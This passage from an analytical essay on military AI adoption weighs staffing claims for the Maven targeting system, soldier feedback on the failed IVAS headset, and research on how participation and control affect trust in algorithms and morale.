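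Records from 2003 cast doubt on the larger number. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war, describes the cell that dealt with urgent targets as a 25-person team at an air base on the Arabian Peninsula. The cell was part of a much larger air operations centre. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, gives the size of the whole centre.

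| Source | Group in 2003 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Orban | The cell for urgent targets | 25 |
| U.S. Air Force | The whole centre before the war | 672 |
| U.S. Air Force | The whole centre on 21 March | 1,966 |
| Probasco | "Time-critical targeting cell" | More than 2,000 |

The 2,000 most likely refers to the whole centre, though Probasco doesn't confirm this. The centre oversaw the entire air campaign, including airspace, refuelling and rescues. If the corps's 20 people did only the job of the 25-person cell, the reduction in staff was 20%, not 99%.

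That may be too low. The 25 may have been a single shift, and they relied on intelligence from elsewhere and consulted other planners before each attack. But the corps's cell also depended on people outside it, including satellite operators and the companies' engineers. A fair comparison would count the supporting staff on both sides or on neither. O'Callaghan has since made a smaller claim. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Economist, he said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. That claim covers planning a whole operation, so it doesn't show how many people the targeting cell saved.

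The number of targets is more informative. In 2003 the centre ran 156 missions against urgent targets, which it defined narrowly as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other mobile or important targets, or about 28 missions a day in total. In 2022, with Maven's help, the corps passed 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to Kraus. Passing on a location takes less work than carrying out a strike, but the difference still suggests that Maven greatly increased what a headquarters could handle.

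The size of the old cell also affects the argument about the Iran war, because a hundredfold cut in staff would leave far less time to think about each target than a cut of a fifth, or even nine tenths. The corps's ambitions are a better reason to worry. Army leaders hope units using Maven will choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

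### The headset that soldiers tested and disliked

The IVAS headset, which Microsoft based on its HoloLens goggles, was supposed to show soldiers maps, night vision and the positions of friendly troops. It grew from a $23 million prototype into a contract worth more than $21 billion, and people cited it as a successful example of frequent user feedback, according to Nextgov's *DOD IG says Army could waste nearly $22 billion on augmented reality* (2022).

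The Army asked soldiers what they thought of the IVAS headset at dozens of "soldier touch points", Army Times (2022) reported. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that user acceptance was a core metric, and that officials tracked it with surveys and used the answers to change the headset. But they never set a minimum level of acceptance, because Army policy didn't require one. A bad result could lead to more changes, but no score was low enough to stop the purchase. The auditors warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that "Soldiers may not want to use". The Army called the warning "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*.

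In a field test that May and June, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that a majority of soldiers had at least one symptom in what seems to be the same test. If it was, and if both figures cover the same symptoms, more than 40% of all the soldiers had symptoms within three hours.

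The test office also found that acceptance "remains low" and that soldiers preferred the equipment they already had. They complained of poor vision in low light, difficulty shooting and an inability to tell friend from foe. These problems could get soldiers killed, so acceptance was about more than comfort or attitude. The same office found that one version of the headset met its requirement for time between major breakdowns. Testers couldn't make a similar pass-or-fail judgment about acceptance because the Army had not set a standard for it.

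Congress refused in late 2022 to pay for thousands more IVAS headsets and funded work on an improved version instead. The test office later found that the Army still had no adequate plan to measure how much the new version had improved, according to Defense Daily. In 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft, and the Army opened a competition for a successor programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command. That September it paid Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet, to build prototypes.

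The soldiers' complaints had an effect mainly because an independent office reported them and Congress controlled the money. Requiring a minimum score from soldiers might have produced the same result earlier. The score would need to come from a practical question, such as whether a soldier would take the headset on patrol instead of current equipment, because a general satisfaction rating can rise for reasons unrelated to the headset, such as friendly testers.

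IVAS might have failed even if soldiers had run the programme. Engineers can change software in weeks, but they can't easily make goggles lighter or widen their field of view. Maven also had patient backers and could replace one algorithm with another. One success and one failure aren't enough to separate the effect of soldiers' authority from the difficulty of the engineering, so IVAS doesn't prove that soldiers need the final say.

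### Being heard without deciding

Consultation can make people think a decision is fairer even when they can't change it. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

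That result is encouraging for an army but also a little worrying, because a touch point might improve soldiers' opinion of the procurement process while the headset still makes them sick. The effect may also wear off. The students took part in a short experiment, whereas a soldier who makes the same complaint at three touch points can see whether anyone has acted on it. If no one has, being asked a fourth time could make things worse.

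Giving people a small amount of real control has a stronger effect. In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people predicted how well high-school students had done on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or their own. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

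In a second experiment, it made little difference whether people could adjust the forecasts by 10 percentiles, 5 or only 2. An adjustment of 2 can't reduce an average error of 17.5 by much, so people seem to have wanted some control but not to have needed much. They also earned more by choosing the model, because it forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, people who had been allowed to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model better than themselves, and more likely to choose it again.

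This helps if the model is good enough to use. But the option to adjust made people trust the same model more, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would work only for good models. It could do harm with the vehicle classifier from the beginning, which is right 95% of the time in clear air but 60% in smoke, while an officer working alone is right 75% of the time. Suppose the option to make tiny adjustments raises the share of officers who use the classifier from 32% to 76%, as in the first experiment, and that the adjustments themselves change nothing.

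| | 32% of officers use the AI | 76% of officers use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right in clear air | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Right in smoke | 70.2% | 63.6% |

The same increase in trust helps in clear air but does harm in smoke. The operators in the 18th Airborne Corps had a better kind of control because they could switch an algorithm off altogether when it stopped working well. Officers who could do that in smoke would be back to 75%.

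In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the adjustment experiment from an earlier study with a similar title. They mostly confirmed its result, though they had some trouble reproducing it. They also found that people were more willing to use a model when they could choose the type of algorithm, but not when they could choose which information went into it. Combining control over the model with control over its forecasts worked no better than either alone. These findings give some support to letting soldiers choose between competing algorithms, as the corps did, but they don't show that soldiers would choose the more accurate one.

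### Participation and morale at work

Researchers have studied worker participation in factories since the 1940s. *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Lester Coch and John French, 1948) compared three ways of introducing job changes at a pyjama factory where production fell and workers left whenever managers changed how a job was done.

| How workers took part | Production after the change | Workers who left in 40 days |
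|---|---|---|
| Managers explained the new job | Fell and barely recovered | 17% |
| Chosen colleagues helped design the job | Recovered in about two weeks | None |
| Everyone helped design the job | Recovered sooner, then rose about 14% above the old level | None |

The middle group is the most useful for an army, since a corps can't have every soldier meet with the engineers. Most of that group contributed only through colleagues, but they did much better than the people who only got an explanation. When the remaining members of the first group later helped design another job, they recovered quickly too, which makes it less likely that they were simply difficult people.

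But the largest group had only 18 people, and the groups did different jobs. When French and two colleagues tried a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, published in 1960, the groups that took part in decisions produced no more than the others. The participants' attitudes improved mainly when they thought it was right for workers to have a say in such matters. *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction*, John Wagner's 1994 review of the research, found that participation tended to improve both, but on average by so little that it might not matter in practice.

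Soldiers are used to orders, and some may feel that choosing software is headquarters' job. But a sergeant who has spent ten years finding targets may think it absurd to be left out. The Norwegian result suggests asking soldiers which decisions they expect to influence before inviting them to take part.

There is no comparable measurement for Scarlet Dragon. In Probasco's account, the clearest signs of higher morale come from company employees, who said they were proud and excited to work with the soldiers. Soldiers may have felt the same, but the study does not seem to have covered their service morale or sense of agency. The Pentagon had not shown much interest in trust either. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* reports that only 11 of the 287 AI-related components in the Pentagon's 2020 research programmes mentioned the word.

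### What users can't report

The Army is using a similar approach for Next Generation Command and Control, which is meant to replace many of the separate systems that commanders use to share maps, orders and targeting data. Starting in September 2025, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tried prototypes in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, and engineers from Anduril and its partners made changes between exercises.

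That same month, the Army's chief technology officer warned in a memo that the prototype was "very high risk". The Army couldn't control which users saw which data, or verify that the software was secure. Officials later said they had dealt with the problems. Soldiers can report that a map loads slowly, but they can't tell that an unauthorised person could read it too. Their feedback therefore needs to be combined with security checks and scored tests. The 18th Airborne Corps had scored tests, since a separate company tested Maven continuously during development.

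Users do have an advantage when a failure is visible and depends on local conditions, as when the algorithm got worse in certain weather. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that repeated experiments in realistic settings teach people where a machine fails, which they need to know to trust it properly. This is plausible, and the corps's operators are a good example. But the report drew on workshops and interviews, so it didn't test whether participants in such experiments catch more errors than people who only receive a manual.

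### Soldiers who took no part

CSIS estimates, based on how fast the number was growing, that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users. Even if 2,000 people had helped to develop it in the exercises, which is a generous guess, they would be 2.5% of users. Most users get the software after others have shaped it. The Army's I Corps brought Maven into its headquarters in six weeks, less time than one of the 18th Airborne Corps's development cycles took.

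Improvements to the tool are the benefit most likely to spread, because they reach these users automatically. If soldiers in North Carolina persuade an engineer to fix an algorithm for bad weather, the fix can help an analyst in Korea who has never heard of them. The tool may not suit other users as well, though, because a workflow designed around one corps's artillery could be awkward for a logistics staff or a navy.

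New operators don't learn a tool's limits just by receiving the software. An operator who has watched an algorithm fail in fog will probably be suspicious the next time fog appears, but a newcomer sees only the current version. A sense of agency is even harder to pass on, because it comes from making the choices oneself. The pyjama workers whose colleagues represented them did well, but they knew and worked beside those colleagues, while a soldier who joins three years later has no such connection to the soldiers who helped develop the tool.

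Who introduces a system and how it is described can affect how much soldiers trust it. F-16 pilots trusted new technology more when a fellow pilot introduced it, and West Point cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as well tested, even though its advice was right only half the time. Telling new users that soldiers helped build Maven could have a similar effect. The claim would be true and would give them a reason to use the software, but they still wouldn't know when to stop using it. The corps could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by sending new users a record of each time its operators switched an algorithm off, including the weather, the terrain and what they had seen go wrong.
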